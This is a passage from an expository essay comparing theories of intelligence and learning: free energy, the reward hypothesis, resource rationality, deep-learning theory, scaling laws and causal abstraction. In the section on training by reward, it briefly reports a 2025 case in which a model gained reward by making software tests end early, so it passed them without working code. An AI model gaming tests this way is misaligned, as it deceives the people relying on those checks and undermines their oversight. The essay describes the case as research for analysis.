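Friston and colleagues have proposed instead that dopamine encodes precision, the brain's confidence in a signal. Colombo and Wright reply that being certain about something is different from being drawn to it, and that a theory that leaves out pleasure can't explain why rewards affect people's happiness more when a drug raises their dopamine. They conclude that the three hypotheses can't be reduced to free energy without losing something, and that the field benefits from having several.

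The first part of this is convincing, because nobody had carried out the derivations that a reduction requires. The second part is weaker, since a young science can have several successful hypotheses only because nobody has found the one that would replace them. Colombo and Wright's examples include researchers who defined "wanting" as expected future reward, which brings two of the three hypotheses closer together.

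### Reward

Sutton had long defended the reward hypothesis, the idea that we can express any goal as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes the bolder claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and all the abilities that go with it.

A squirrel whose only reward is not being hungry has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the places and mislead rivals who are watching. Its perception, planning, memory and social skill all serve one goal. Silver and colleagues think this shared goal explains why each ability exists, which a separate theory of perception or memory leaves out.

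Their example from AI is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. Earlier programmers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero received no reward until the end of a game, then 1 for a win or –1 for a loss. It discovered new openings, learned to play safe when ahead, and combined all its skills without human help.

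Silver and colleagues hypothesize that language and other abilities will appear as by-products when an agent pursues almost any simple reward in a rich enough world. They concede that we can produce any behaviour by choosing a reward for it, such as a reward for each grammatical sentence, but the hypothesis would be empty if it claimed only this. They allow one exception, for behaviour an animal needs before it has had a chance to learn, such as a newborn gazelle running from a lion.

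Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that a single number can't adequately represent several conflicting goals. Suppose an animal needs both food and safety to survive. It can choose a field with 10 units of food and no safety, a burrow with 10 of safety and no food, or a hedge with 4 of each. If it values each unit of food at $w$ and each unit of safety at $1-w$, the field is worth $10w$, the burrow $10(1-w)$ and the hedge 4. Either the field or the burrow is always worth at least 5, so no weighting will make the animal choose the hedge, even though it can survive only there.

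This counts against adding up goals with fixed weights, but not against single numbers in general. If the reward is whichever of food and safety is smaller, the hedge is easily the best choice. Vamplew and colleagues' point about flexibility is harder to answer. An agent that tracks food and water separately can change its behaviour as soon as it gets thirsty, much as a learner with a successor representation can adapt when the canteen moves, but an agent that has seen only the total has to learn again. They add that evolution selects only for reproduction, yet has built animals with many drives, such as pain, which needs an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours.

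The reward hypothesis also has a limit that doesn't depend on conflicting goals. Suppose a hospital wants its robots to keep left in both of its corridors or right in both, and doesn't mind which. If the reward depends only on the corridor and the side, let it be $a_L$ or $a_R$ in one corridor and $b_L$ or $b_R$ in the other. Then

$$(a_L + b_L) + (a_R + b_R) = (a_L + b_R) + (a_R + b_L)$$

The two consistent robots together earn exactly as much reward as the two inconsistent ones, so the consistent robots can't both earn more than each inconsistent one. The hospital can fix this by making the reward depend on what the robot did earlier, but then somebody has to decide which of its earlier actions should count.

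Other critics think the hypothesis credits reward with results that come from other sources. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) likens the hypothesis to radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by rewards and punishments without referring to the mind, and denies that the hypothesis can explain language, knowledge or social intelligence. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) argues that systems trained by reward would have no intelligence without the assumptions their designers build in. For example, AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of Go and a method for searching through possible moves, and reward selected among the strategies that this design could represent.

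### Training by reward since 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an experiment on a language model that had learned only to predict text. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems and for setting out its answers in the right format, but showed it no worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult American school competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to check its own steps and try other approaches, as Silver and colleagues would have expected.

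But the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human reasoning. Later in 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training with reward. The trained models did much better on the first attempt, but with hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original models solved as many or more. A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem has about a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. Training could greatly raise its first-attempt score just by making a rare good solution common. But researchers at Nvidia found that longer training led to solutions the original model never produced, at least on some tasks. Reward can therefore add abilities as well as bring out existing ones, though neither study shows what it could do without the human text.

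Designers also have to supplement the reward for a correct answer. A common method has the model attempt the same question several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of programs that search for information, adds a bonus of up to 0.25 for finding useful material. Suppose five failed attempts receive bonuses of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The average is 0.1, so the method reinforces the two attempts that scored 0.2. A perfect answer scores 1, so a program can't do better by finding useful material and answering wrongly.

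An agent trained on a badly chosen reward learns the wrong behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that maximised its reward by learning to make software tests end early, which let it pass them without writing code that worked. Vamplew and colleagues had warned that a single reward would make unsafe behaviour more likely, and they prefer agents that weigh several goals explicitly. Weighing several goals would have helped here only if one of them had measured whether the code worked.

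### Bounded rationality

An agent also has to decide how long to think. In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people can't make ideal decisions because their time, knowledge and ability to calculate are limited, so they settle for options that are good enough. Silver and colleagues assume similar limits for their agent, which might still be deciding whether to run when a lion attacks, but they don't work out how long it should think.

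Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths set out in 2020, does this. If $H$ is the set of procedures that a brain or computer is able to run, the best one is

$$h^* = \underset{h \in H}{\arg\max}\; \big(\mathbb{E}[u(h)] - \mathbb{E}[c(h)]\big)$$

where $u(h)$ is the value of the result that procedure $h$ produces and $c(h)$ is the cost of running it, in time or effort. The researcher calculates the best procedure and compares it with what people do. If they differ, the researcher reconsiders which procedures are available and what they cost. People needn't do this calculation themselves, since evolution or practice may have led them to a good procedure.

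One success of this approach concerns anchoring, a bias towards whatever number we think of first. Asked when George Washington became US president, many people start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and adjust upwards, but they tend to stop before the right answer, 1789.

Suppose someone's first guess is 32 units too low and each adjustment halves the error. If each unit of error costs one point and each adjustment costs three, the total cost after $n$ adjustments is

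$$\frac{32}{2^n} + 3n$$

which comes to 32, 19, 14, 13 and 14 for $n$ from 0 to 4. The best policy is to stop after three adjustments, with an answer still 4 units too low. So a person who uses their time perfectly will be biased. If adjustments cost six points each, they should stop after two and be 8 units out. If errors cost twice as much instead, they should make four adjustments and be only 2 units out.

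Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues tested this in 2018 with an estimation task in which they separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. In two experiments, people adjusted less from the starting number when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, whether they had generated that number themselves or been given it. In earlier studies, paying people for accuracy had often failed to reduce anchoring on supplied numbers, perhaps because people didn't know which way to adjust.

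Many theories would predict that people try harder when the reward is larger. This principle's distinctive prediction is how much harder they try, which depends on how much effort thinking takes, and that is difficult to measure in people. A theorist who finds too little adjustment can always suppose that thinking takes more effort than it seemed. The computation a machine uses is easier to measure. A program that can make a million adjustments a second should show almost no anchoring if it follows the same formula, so the principle could explain both differences and similarities in how people and machines behave.

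### What would count against each principle

All three principles leave something for the theorist to choose, and they exclude nothing until the theorist has chosen it.

| Principle | What theorists choose | What would then count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | The agent's model of the world, including its preferences | Later firing or choices that depart from those calculated from earlier data |
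| Reward | The reward | Agents that get very good at earning a simple reward in a rich world without developing a wide range of abilities |
| Resource rationality | The available procedures and their costs | People who think no longer when time is cheap or errors are expensive |

The cultured neurons and the anchoring task provided tests of this kind, but reward has had no equally clean test. AlphaZero's world was simple, and language models learn from people before they learn from reward. DeepMind's XLand project came closer in 2021 by training agents from scratch in thousands of simulated playgrounds. The agents learned to experiment and to use simple tools, but their worlds were still much less complex than a squirrel's.

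The principles are harder to test against one another because theorists can translate between them. Theorists can turn a reward into a preference by treating rewarding outcomes as probable. They can also rewrite free energy as a penalty for moving a belief away from the prior, minus a benefit for how well the new belief explains the observation. For the newcomer who hears the plates, this gives $0.193 - (-0.500) = 0.693$, the same value as before.

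The principles make different predictions about information that an agent can't use. Under active inference, learning something has value in itself. An agent that cares only about food or money should not give up any of it for news that won't affect how much it gets. In experiments, monkeys have given up some of their water to find out early how much they were about to receive, although knowing didn't change the amount.

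Rival theorists can also explain this, although it seems to favour active inference. A reward theorist can add a reward for curiosity. A resource-rational theorist can say that seeking information is usually worthwhile, so doing it from habit takes less effort than deciding each time. These explanations predict different results in a long experiment where the information is never useful. A habit should fade as the animal learns that seeking information brings no benefit, while a built-in taste for information should last.

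## Mathematical theories of learning in networks

Theories based on free energy, reward and bounded rationality describe how an agent should behave once somebody has specified its goals and its model of the world. They explain much less about how it could acquire that model. Tomaso Poggio, who worked with Marr on vision, thinks this gap is serious enough to change Marr's three levels of analysis. The Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio* describes how he added learning as a fourth level. Someone who knew how a system learns might be able to predict what it will learn from given experiences without examining the finished system.

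### Why learning works at all

A network learns by adjusting its parameters. A program measures the loss on the training examples, works out which change to the parameters would lower it fastest, and takes a small step that way. This is gradient descent. If $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step, or learning rate, then

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta)$$

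Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples, and by the standards of older statistics they should generalise badly. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through any ten points, but it usually swings wildly between them. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks with over a million parameters on 50,000 randomly labelled photographs. The networks memorised the labels, although there was no pattern to find. When trained with the correct labels, the same networks did well on new photographs. So the number of parameters can't explain why they generalise. The explanation has to involve the data, or how gradient descent arrives at one of the many parameter settings that fit.

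It is also odd that gradient descent finds a good fit at all, since a ball rolling down a rugged hillside usually stops in a high hollow. Ganguli explains that such hollows are rare when there are many directions to move in. Suppose the ground at a flat spot is equally likely to curve up or down in each direction, independently of the others. In two dimensions, the spot is a hollow one time in four. In 100 dimensions, the chance is about one in $10^{30}$, so nearly every flat spot has a way down. In real networks the directions aren't independent, and near the bottom most of them curve up, so hollows tend to be low, where the error is small. This explains why networks do well on their training examples, but not why they generalise, since the networks that memorised random labels also did well on their training examples.

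### Functions with small parts

A knockout tournament for eight players has seven matches, and each match involves only two of them. The winner depends on all eight, but no match does. Poggio's principle of sparse compositionality is that the functions worth learning are like this. However many inputs they have, we can build them from parts with only a few inputs each, such as

$$f = h_7\big(h_5(h_1(x_1,x_2),\,h_2(x_3,x_4)),\; h_6(h_3(x_5,x_6),\,h_4(x_7,x_8))\big)$$

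Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, calculated how much a network gains from having the same structure. Let $n$ be the number of inputs, $\varepsilon$ the largest error we will accept, and $m$ the smoothness, roughly how many times we can differentiate the function. A shallow network has a single layer of units between input and output. The numbers of units needed grow as

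$$N_{\text{shallow}} \sim \varepsilon^{-n/m}, \qquad N_{\text{deep}} \sim (n-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/m}$$

With eight inputs, a smoothness of 1 and an error of 0.1, the shallow network needs $10^8$ units and the deep one needs $7 \times 100 = 700$, ignoring constants. To approximate a function that changes no faster than its inputs, we need to sample each input at about ten points. The resulting grid has $10^8$ combinations for all eight inputs together, but only 100 for each of the deep network's seven pairs. With 16 inputs, the shallow network needs $10^{16}$ units and the deep one 1,500.

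The bound for shallow networks is the best possible for smooth functions in general, but some compositional functions are much easier for them to represent. For example, a shallow network can add up eight prices with one unit. Poggio and colleagues therefore also cite particular functions that shallow networks provably can't represent efficiently. Their theorem for deep networks assumes that the wiring contains the function's structure. It shows that good parameters exist but doesn't show that gradient descent will find them.

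Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a reason to expect such a structure in real tasks. They prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has it. We can break any calculation down into logic gates with a few inputs each, and "efficiently" means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs to the function.

This theorem doesn't explain learning, because a function can be compositionally sparse and still not be learnable. A good cipher is compositionally sparse because it is quick to compute, yet its designers meant it to be impossible to learn from examples of messages and their encrypted versions. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, gives the partial answer that a learner can succeed if the data show it the intermediate steps. A child learns long multiplication far more easily from worked examples than from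 questions and answers alone. Text contains many intermediate steps, which may be one reason why models learn so much from predicting the next word.

*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) objects that the path of a mass pulled by several others does not come from a few functions that each take a few inputs. I think we can answer this objection.

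Astronomers' programs calculate such paths by adding up the forces between pairs of bodies over many short steps, and the definition allows many parts. The example still shows how little the definition excludes.

Poggio also predicts from this principle that engineers should be able to remove most of the connections in certain layers of a language model without doing much harm, and cites cases where they removed up to 99 per cent. Many theories would predict some redundancy, though. The more distinctive prediction is that each unit will need about the same number of connections however wide the network becomes.

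### Genericity

Suppose 20 inputs are each 1 or –1 and a network has to learn their product. The function is easy to compute and compositionally sparse. But any 19 of the inputs reveal nothing about the answer, so early in training gradient descent has almost nothing to follow. Poggio's principle of genericity is that real tasks are rarely like this, because their general character doesn't depend on where we put the zero of each scale. If we shift the inputs of a two-input product by $c$, we get

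$$(x_1 + c)(x_2 + c) = x_1x_2 + c\,x_1 + c\,x_2 + c^2$$

and the terms with a single input give gradient descent somewhere to start.

The algebra is certain, but nobody has proved that the functions we care about are generic in a way that makes them learnable. Poggio and Gabrieli call this a conjecture. Poggio's *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a draft written with the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT, calls both principles logical inevitabilities in its prologue, yet a later chapter has "Genericity Conjecture" in its title. The prologue's claim depends on the assumption that the choice of coordinates doesn't matter.

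Even with that assumption, the signal may be useless. If we shift all 20 inputs by 0.1, each single-input term has a coefficient of $0.1^{19}$, or $10^{-19}$, which is far too small to detect. Poggio and Gabrieli do require the simple terms to be "sufficiently strong", so the argument depends on how strong they are in real tasks, which researchers would have to measure.

### Learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying the training of neural networks as physicists study motion, and calls the resulting theory learning mechanics. The theory would predict averages over many parameters and examples rather than guarantee worst-case behavior, and experiments could contradict it. Researchers can record every parameter of a neural network at every training step, but neuroscientists can't record a brain this completely.

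Some of their evidence comes from networks simple enough to solve exactly. Take one that multiplies its input by one parameter and then by another. Let $u$ be the product of the two parameters and $s$ the strength of the pattern to be learned. If the parameters start out equal and the steps are very small, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s - u)$$

Starting from $u = 0.001$, the network half learns a pattern of strength 2 by time 1.9, and one of strength 0.5 by time 6.2. With only one layer, the equation would be $du/dt = s - u$, and the network would half learn both by time 0.7. Depth therefore makes the network learn strong patterns first, as Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014. If real regularities are stronger than chance ones, and training stops early enough, a network can generalise even though it has enough parameters to fit the noise. Networks in practical use often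 learn simpler functions first too, but theorists can't yet solve the equations that describe how these networks learn.

Physicists have also calculated the best performance that a network with several layers could achieve. *How AI Learns*, from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, reports that Jean Barbier's team now plans to test whether practical training methods can reach it. This limit could show engineers how much they can still improve their networks, as Carnot's formula does for engines.

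Other theorists study networks that are infinitely wide, much as physicists derive gas laws by imagining infinitely many particles. In one version of this limit, the hidden units hardly change during training, which makes the mathematics easy but leaves out the learning of new features. In another version, which scales down the network's output more strongly, the hidden units do change. Engineers can use this second version to tune the learning rate on a small network and keep nearly the same value for a large one.

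Simon and colleagues also cite simple laws, including one about the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum where the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}ax^2$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance $x$ from the minimum by $1 - \eta a$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature $a$ of 19, the factor is –0.9, so the network overshoots the minimum at each step but still gets closer to it. With a curvature of 21, the factor is –1.1, and each step takes the network further away. The steps start to diverge when $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$. When researchers train real networks on all the data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there. Theorists understand fairly well why it stops rising, but not why it rises.

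The remaining evidence is that networks with different designs behave alike, including the disputed convergence of their representations.

Simon and colleagues admit that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning, and they answer several objections to their programme:

- Theorists have tried for decades. They reply that the most interesting systems are new and that experiments are quick and cheap.
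- Language models are too complicated. A theory of one component can still help, as the rule for learning rates does.
- What matters is how a model behaves. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of abilities and goals to psychology.
- We need a theory of data instead. They think we need both.
- AI will understand itself first. They expect breakthroughs to come from people working with AI, and think human oversight will require a theory that people can follow.

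The comparison with physics is reasonable, but it also means learning mechanics alone won't predict whether an agent will break out of its test environment. The expectation about breakthroughs looks less secure than it did in April, because AI models have since supplied crucial steps in major proofs. The point about oversight holds no matter who finds the theory.

### What scaling laws leave unexplained

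For training data, a scaling law has the form

$$L(P) = L_\infty + A\,P^{-\alpha}$$

where $P$ is the number of tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, and $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of data will remove. Developers can extend the curve to larger runs, but the law doesn't explain why it has this shape, or why $\alpha$ has the value it does.

Ganguli cites *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), which he worked on. The derivation starts from two properties of text. The correlation between tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. The uncertainty about the next token also falls towards its floor as the context length $n$ grows, roughly as $n^{-\gamma}$.

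In a sample of $P$ tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about $P^{-1/2}$. A model can't detect real correlations weaker than that, so it can use context only up to a distance $n^*$ where

$$(n^*)^{-\beta} = P^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n^* = P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If it makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss above the floor will fall as $(n^*)^{-\gamma}$, which gives

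$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}$$

For a collection of simple stories, $\gamma$ is 0.325 and $\beta$ is 0.88, so $\alpha$ should be 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, $\alpha$ should be 0.141. Halving the excess loss would take about 42 times as many stories, or 136 times as much Wikipedia text. Small language models trained from scratch closely followed the predicted slopes.

This is a success because the team adjusted nothing to fit those slopes. They used trained networks to estimate $\gamma$, but different designs gave similar values. The derivation only covers cases where performance is limited by a shortage of data, rather than of parameters or computing power. The useful context in the experiments was only a few tens of tokens long, whereas leading models can take in over 100,000.

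In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found scaling laws even when the data contained no power laws. They trained small transformers to predict a random walk among about 8,000 points joined by random links. The loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. The next step of such a walk depends only on the current point, so a longer context couldn't have helped. The transformers must have been improving their estimates of where each point leads, so scaling laws probably have more than one cause. Cagnetta and colleagues include this kind of improvement in their equations, but assume that in language it happens too quickly to determine the exponent.

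The two teams also treat the floor differently. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate it as part of their fit, and get an exponent of about 0.5 for ordinary text. Cagnetta and colleagues rescale the whole loss, which treats the floor as negligible over the range they tested. Suppose the floor is 1, and a hundred times as much data cuts the excess loss from 1 to 0.1. The exponent for the excess is 0.5, but the total loss falls only from 2 to 1.1, which gives an exponent of about 0.13. The experiments differ in other ways, so neither result refutes the other, but a close match under one definition of the exponent may not hold under the other. Simon and colleagues count the derivation as progress but conclude that no theory yet reliably predicts these exponents in realistic settings.

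### Learning as compression

In their textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai et al., 2026), Yi Ma and three colleagues treat learning as the search for a few dimensions hidden among many in the data. A photograph of a clock with one hand might have 10,000 pixels, but if only the hand moves, its angle determines every pixel. The photographs therefore lie along a curve in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and a learner that finds the curve can store each photograph as a single number.

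Ma's team interprets the layers of a network as successive steps of an algorithm that compresses data. Suppose the data lie along the horizontal axis and noise has moved a point to (3, 1). If each layer halves the distance to the axis, the point moves to (3, 0.5), then (3, 0.25), and so on. Adding layers is like running the algorithm for longer. With a more elaborate measure of code length, the team also interprets transformers this way and derives simpler designs of its own.

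This suggests another reason why large networks generalise. A million parameters may be harmless if the only structure to learn in the data is a curve. But developers train ordinary language models to predict tokens, not to shorten this particular code, so researchers have to check whether the models' layers shorten it. Simon and colleagues expect some account of this kind to be right, but want to know how training produces the compression and what makes it fail. Ma's team limits its theory to knowledge acquired as memory, and leaves more advanced forms of intelligence as open problems.

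### Whether brains learn by backpropagation

Engineers usually calculate the gradient by backpropagation. After the network produces an output, a program works backwards from the error, layer by layer, and uses the strength of each connection to find how much the earlier units contributed to it. In 1989 Francis Crick argued that brains were unlikely to do this. Signals normally travel one way along a nerve fibre, so a brain would need a second set of connections, with strengths that matched the first, to carry errors back.

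In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn even if its feedback connections don't exactly match its forward ones. They sent errors back through fixed random connections, and the forward connections gradually changed until this feedback became useful. Two years later, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that such methods did much worse than backpropagation on harder image-recognition tasks. Poggio's draft lectures propose a small circuit in the cortex from which gradient descent would emerge, but this, like the 2016 result, shows only what a brain could do.

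Direct evidence is scarce. In 2023 Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues reported an experiment in which mice learned to rotate a pattern on a screen by changing the activity of two groups of four or five neurons. The groups had opposite effects on the pattern. Signals in the neurons' outer branches carried information about errors and rewards, and their sign depended on which group a neuron belonged to. A single reward signal broadcast to the whole brain couldn't have produced that difference. But backpropagation is only one of several methods that give each neuron its own learning signal. In another, which Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues defended in 2024, activity first settles into the pattern the network should have produced, and the connections change afterwards.

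A brain could also follow the gradient roughly without calculating it. If a small change $\Delta w$ to the connections lowers the loss, then

$$\nabla L \cdot \Delta w < 0$$

which means that the change points less than 90 degrees away from the steepest way down. The exact angle matters a great deal. A learner that tries random changes to a million connections, and keeps those that help, moves at almost a right angle to the best direction. Each step gains it only about a thousandth as much as following the gradient would.

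Ganguli's argument about hollows should apply to any brain that improves in small steps. The bounds for deep and shallow networks don't depend on how a system learns, so they would hold for any brain function with the right structure. But a neuron in the cortex typically has thousands of inputs, so the parts with few inputs can't simply be neurons. Poggio thinks that language and reasoning are good candidates for sparse compositionality, but that emotions, drives and the regulation of the body may not be. The $2/\eta$ law depends on the details of gradient descent and probably won't carry over to brains.

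Results that come mainly from the data are more likely to apply to both brains and machines. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to describe natural images using as few active units as possible. Its units came to respond to edges, as many cells in the visual cortex do. Networks trained by backpropagation to recognise objects also develop edge detectors.

Language is a harder case. The Wikipedia collection that Cagnetta and colleagues used has about 103 million words, close to Ganguli's estimate of what a person encounters. Networks trained on it gained little from context more than about 32 tokens back. People who learned language only by detecting correlations between words should have a similar limit, yet a child can follow a story for half an hour. Children also see what the words refer to, and they may begin with better assumptions about how sentences work. Such assumptions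 can help machines too. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that, in simple artificial languages, networks that apply the same operation at every position learn from less data than transformers do.

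## What a formal unifying account would have to provide

The mathematics of learning may explain why a trained network and a visual cortex both develop edge detectors, but not how an animal or a machine decides what to do next. A formal account that covered both would need a domain, measurable quantities, terms for limited resources, rules that connect levels of analysis, predictions that carry over across kinds of systems, and conditions under which it would be false.

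### Domain, measurement and limits

The domain is the set of systems that the account covers. Without a defined domain, the account's defenders can dismiss any awkward case as outside its scope. Abbas and colleagues include wasps, ant colonies, slime moulds and language models. Some of them also want to base intelligence on homeostasis, a living thing's ability to keep conditions such as its temperature within safe limits. That would exclude a chess program. The definition of the domain also has to specify what counts as part of an agent, because GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around it. Several researchers could test a proposed domain by separately using it to sort the same list of unfamiliar systems and comparing their answers.

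Researchers can check whether one law holds for animals, people and machines only if they can measure the same quantities in all three. Giving all three the same task doesn't guarantee this. As Abbas and colleagues point out, a box-opening task for primates depends on hands, which dolphins don't have. People also tend to choose tasks they do well, such as drawing analogies, and to neglect tasks that rely on smell. A good measure should give much the same result when researchers replace one suitable task with another.

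Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, proposes a measure that doesn't require an agent to have hands or use words. It divides the goal-directed physical work an agent brings about by the amount of information it irreversibly processes. The work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the agent had been passive, so an agent gets no credit for an avalanche it only watched. But someone still has to decide which part of the work serves a goal. The measure would also seem to rank a crane driver who lifts 20 tonnes by pulling a lever above a mathematician who proves a theorem on paper.

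A unifying account needs terms for limits on data, time, memory and energy, because different limits can make similar agents behave differently. A scrub jay remembers where it hid hundreds of nuts, while a person would write down the locations. Researchers can test the account by changing one limit, keeping the others fixed and predicting how much behaviour will change, as Lieder and Griffiths did when they increased the penalty for taking time in the anchoring task.

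Not every limit is useful for this. Fagan builds on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$:

$$E_{\min} = kT \ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so a 20-watt brain could afford nearly $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures a second. If each of its roughly 100 trillion connections erased ten bits a second, it would use less than a millionth of that allowance. The energy a neuron needs to fire is a much tighter limit, and probably explains more.

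### When a system implements a procedure

Scientists have used Marr's levels of analysis for over 40 years, but Abbas and colleagues call the scheme "entirely informal". Most researchers agree that facts about neurons should limit what psychologists can claim about mental procedures. But without exact rules connecting the levels, a psychologist can propose a procedure and a neuroscientist can propose a circuit, and neither can prove that the two conflict.

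*Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) connects the levels by measuring how much information neurons carry about a task. This can show where the information is, but not that the brain uses it. In the chip Jonas and Kording studied, some transistors carried information about the screen's brightness without directly helping to set it.

Causal abstraction is a stricter method. Researchers change something inside the system, make the matching change in the procedure they think it follows, and check that both give the same result. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task psychologists use to study abstract thought. Someone sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. For two diamonds followed by a smile and a frown, the answer is no, because the first pair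 matches and the second doesn't. People and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed it.

One procedure uses two intermediate variables. $B_1$ records whether the first pair matches, $B_2$ records whether the second does, and the answer is yes if $B_1 = B_2$. Here is a simplified version of a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. We code each picture as 0 or 1, and the network calculates

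$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

$$y = |h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4|$$

where $y = 0$ means yes. We propose that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together play the part of $B_1$, with two zeros meaning "match", and that $h_3$ and $h_4$ play the part of $B_2$.

To test this, we show the network a pair of diamonds, followed by a smile and a frown. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 0, and either $h_3$ or $h_4$ is 1, so $y = 1$ and the answer is no. We then run the network on an input whose first pair differs, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, which gives $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$. If we copy these two values into the original run, $y$ becomes 0 and the answer changes to yes. When we change $B_1$ in the procedure from "match" to "differ", both pairs differ, so the procedure's answer also changes to yes.

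In general, the system $L$ implements the procedure $H$ under a given mapping if

$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(L_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every change $i$ that the mapping covers. Here $\tau$ translates the system's states into the procedure's, and $\omega$ translates the changes.

A wrong mapping can fail this test. Suppose we had matched $B_1$ with $h_1$ alone. If the differing pair has $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, then $h_1 = 0$, and copying it changes nothing, so the network still outputs no while the procedure outputs yes. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) works through a similar mismatch. Researchers usually score a mapping by the proportion of swaps for which the network and the procedure give the same output.

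Some changes to a physical system have no counterpart in a simpler description of it. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of replacing an object's velocity, height and mass with its kinetic and potential energy. The replacement works if we don't allow changes to the mass, which would alter both energies together.

In a trained network, each variable usually involves many units, and each unit many variables. Geiger and colleagues couldn't find $B_1$ and $B_2$ in separate groups of units in a network that had learned the task. They found both variables after rotating the activity, that is, describing it in new coordinates, such as $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ instead of $a$ and $b$.

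*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats tests of behaviour as the special case of causal abstraction in which the higher-level description has only an input and an output. Causal abstraction can therefore connect a system's procedure and parts to Marr's question of what the system does, but it doesn't cover why the system should do it.

### From Bayes' rule to noisy neurons

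Abbas and colleagues suggest linking all three levels, with Bayesian inference as the problem, random sampling as the procedure for solving it, and neurons as the parts that carry it out.

The hospital newcomer who hears plates clattering should give the canteen a probability of 0.8. That is easy to calculate for two possibilities, but 30 yes-or-no questions have over a billion combinations of answers. Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, avoids adding them all up. It moves at random among the possibilities in such a way that it spends the right share of its time on each. Suppose that at each step it moves from "ward" to "canteen" with probability 0.4, and back with probability 0.1. Once it has spent long enough moving around, the traffic in the two directions balances,

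$$0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.8 \times 0.1$$

so it spends 80 per cent of its time on "canteen". To set these rates, it needs to know only that the canteen is four times as likely as the ward.

Sampling gives up precision. Sixteen independent samples would estimate the 0.8 with a typical error of 0.1, but here each step tends to repeat the one before, so the same accuracy takes about 48 steps. Sampling also affects behaviour. If asked where the corridor leads, someone who knew the exact probability would always say the canteen, while someone who took a single sample would say so only 80 per cent of the time. Behaviour that fits Bayes' rule is therefore weak evidence of how people reach their answers, and *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) warns against assuming that people who behave this way apply the rule in their heads.

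Buesing, Bill and colleagues (2011), in *Neural Dynamics as Sampling*, worked out how neurons could do the sampling. Each neuron $k$ stands for a yes-or-no variable $z_k$. When it fires, $z_k$ becomes 1 for a fixed time and then returns to 0 unless the neuron fires again. The network samples correctly if each neuron's electrical potential is

$$u_k = \ln \frac{p(z_k = 1 \mid \text{the other variables})}{p(z_k = 0 \mid \text{the other variables})}$$

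For a family of probabilities called Boltzmann distributions, a neuron can calculate this by adding up its inputs:

$$u_k = b_k + \sum_i W_{ki}\, z_i$$

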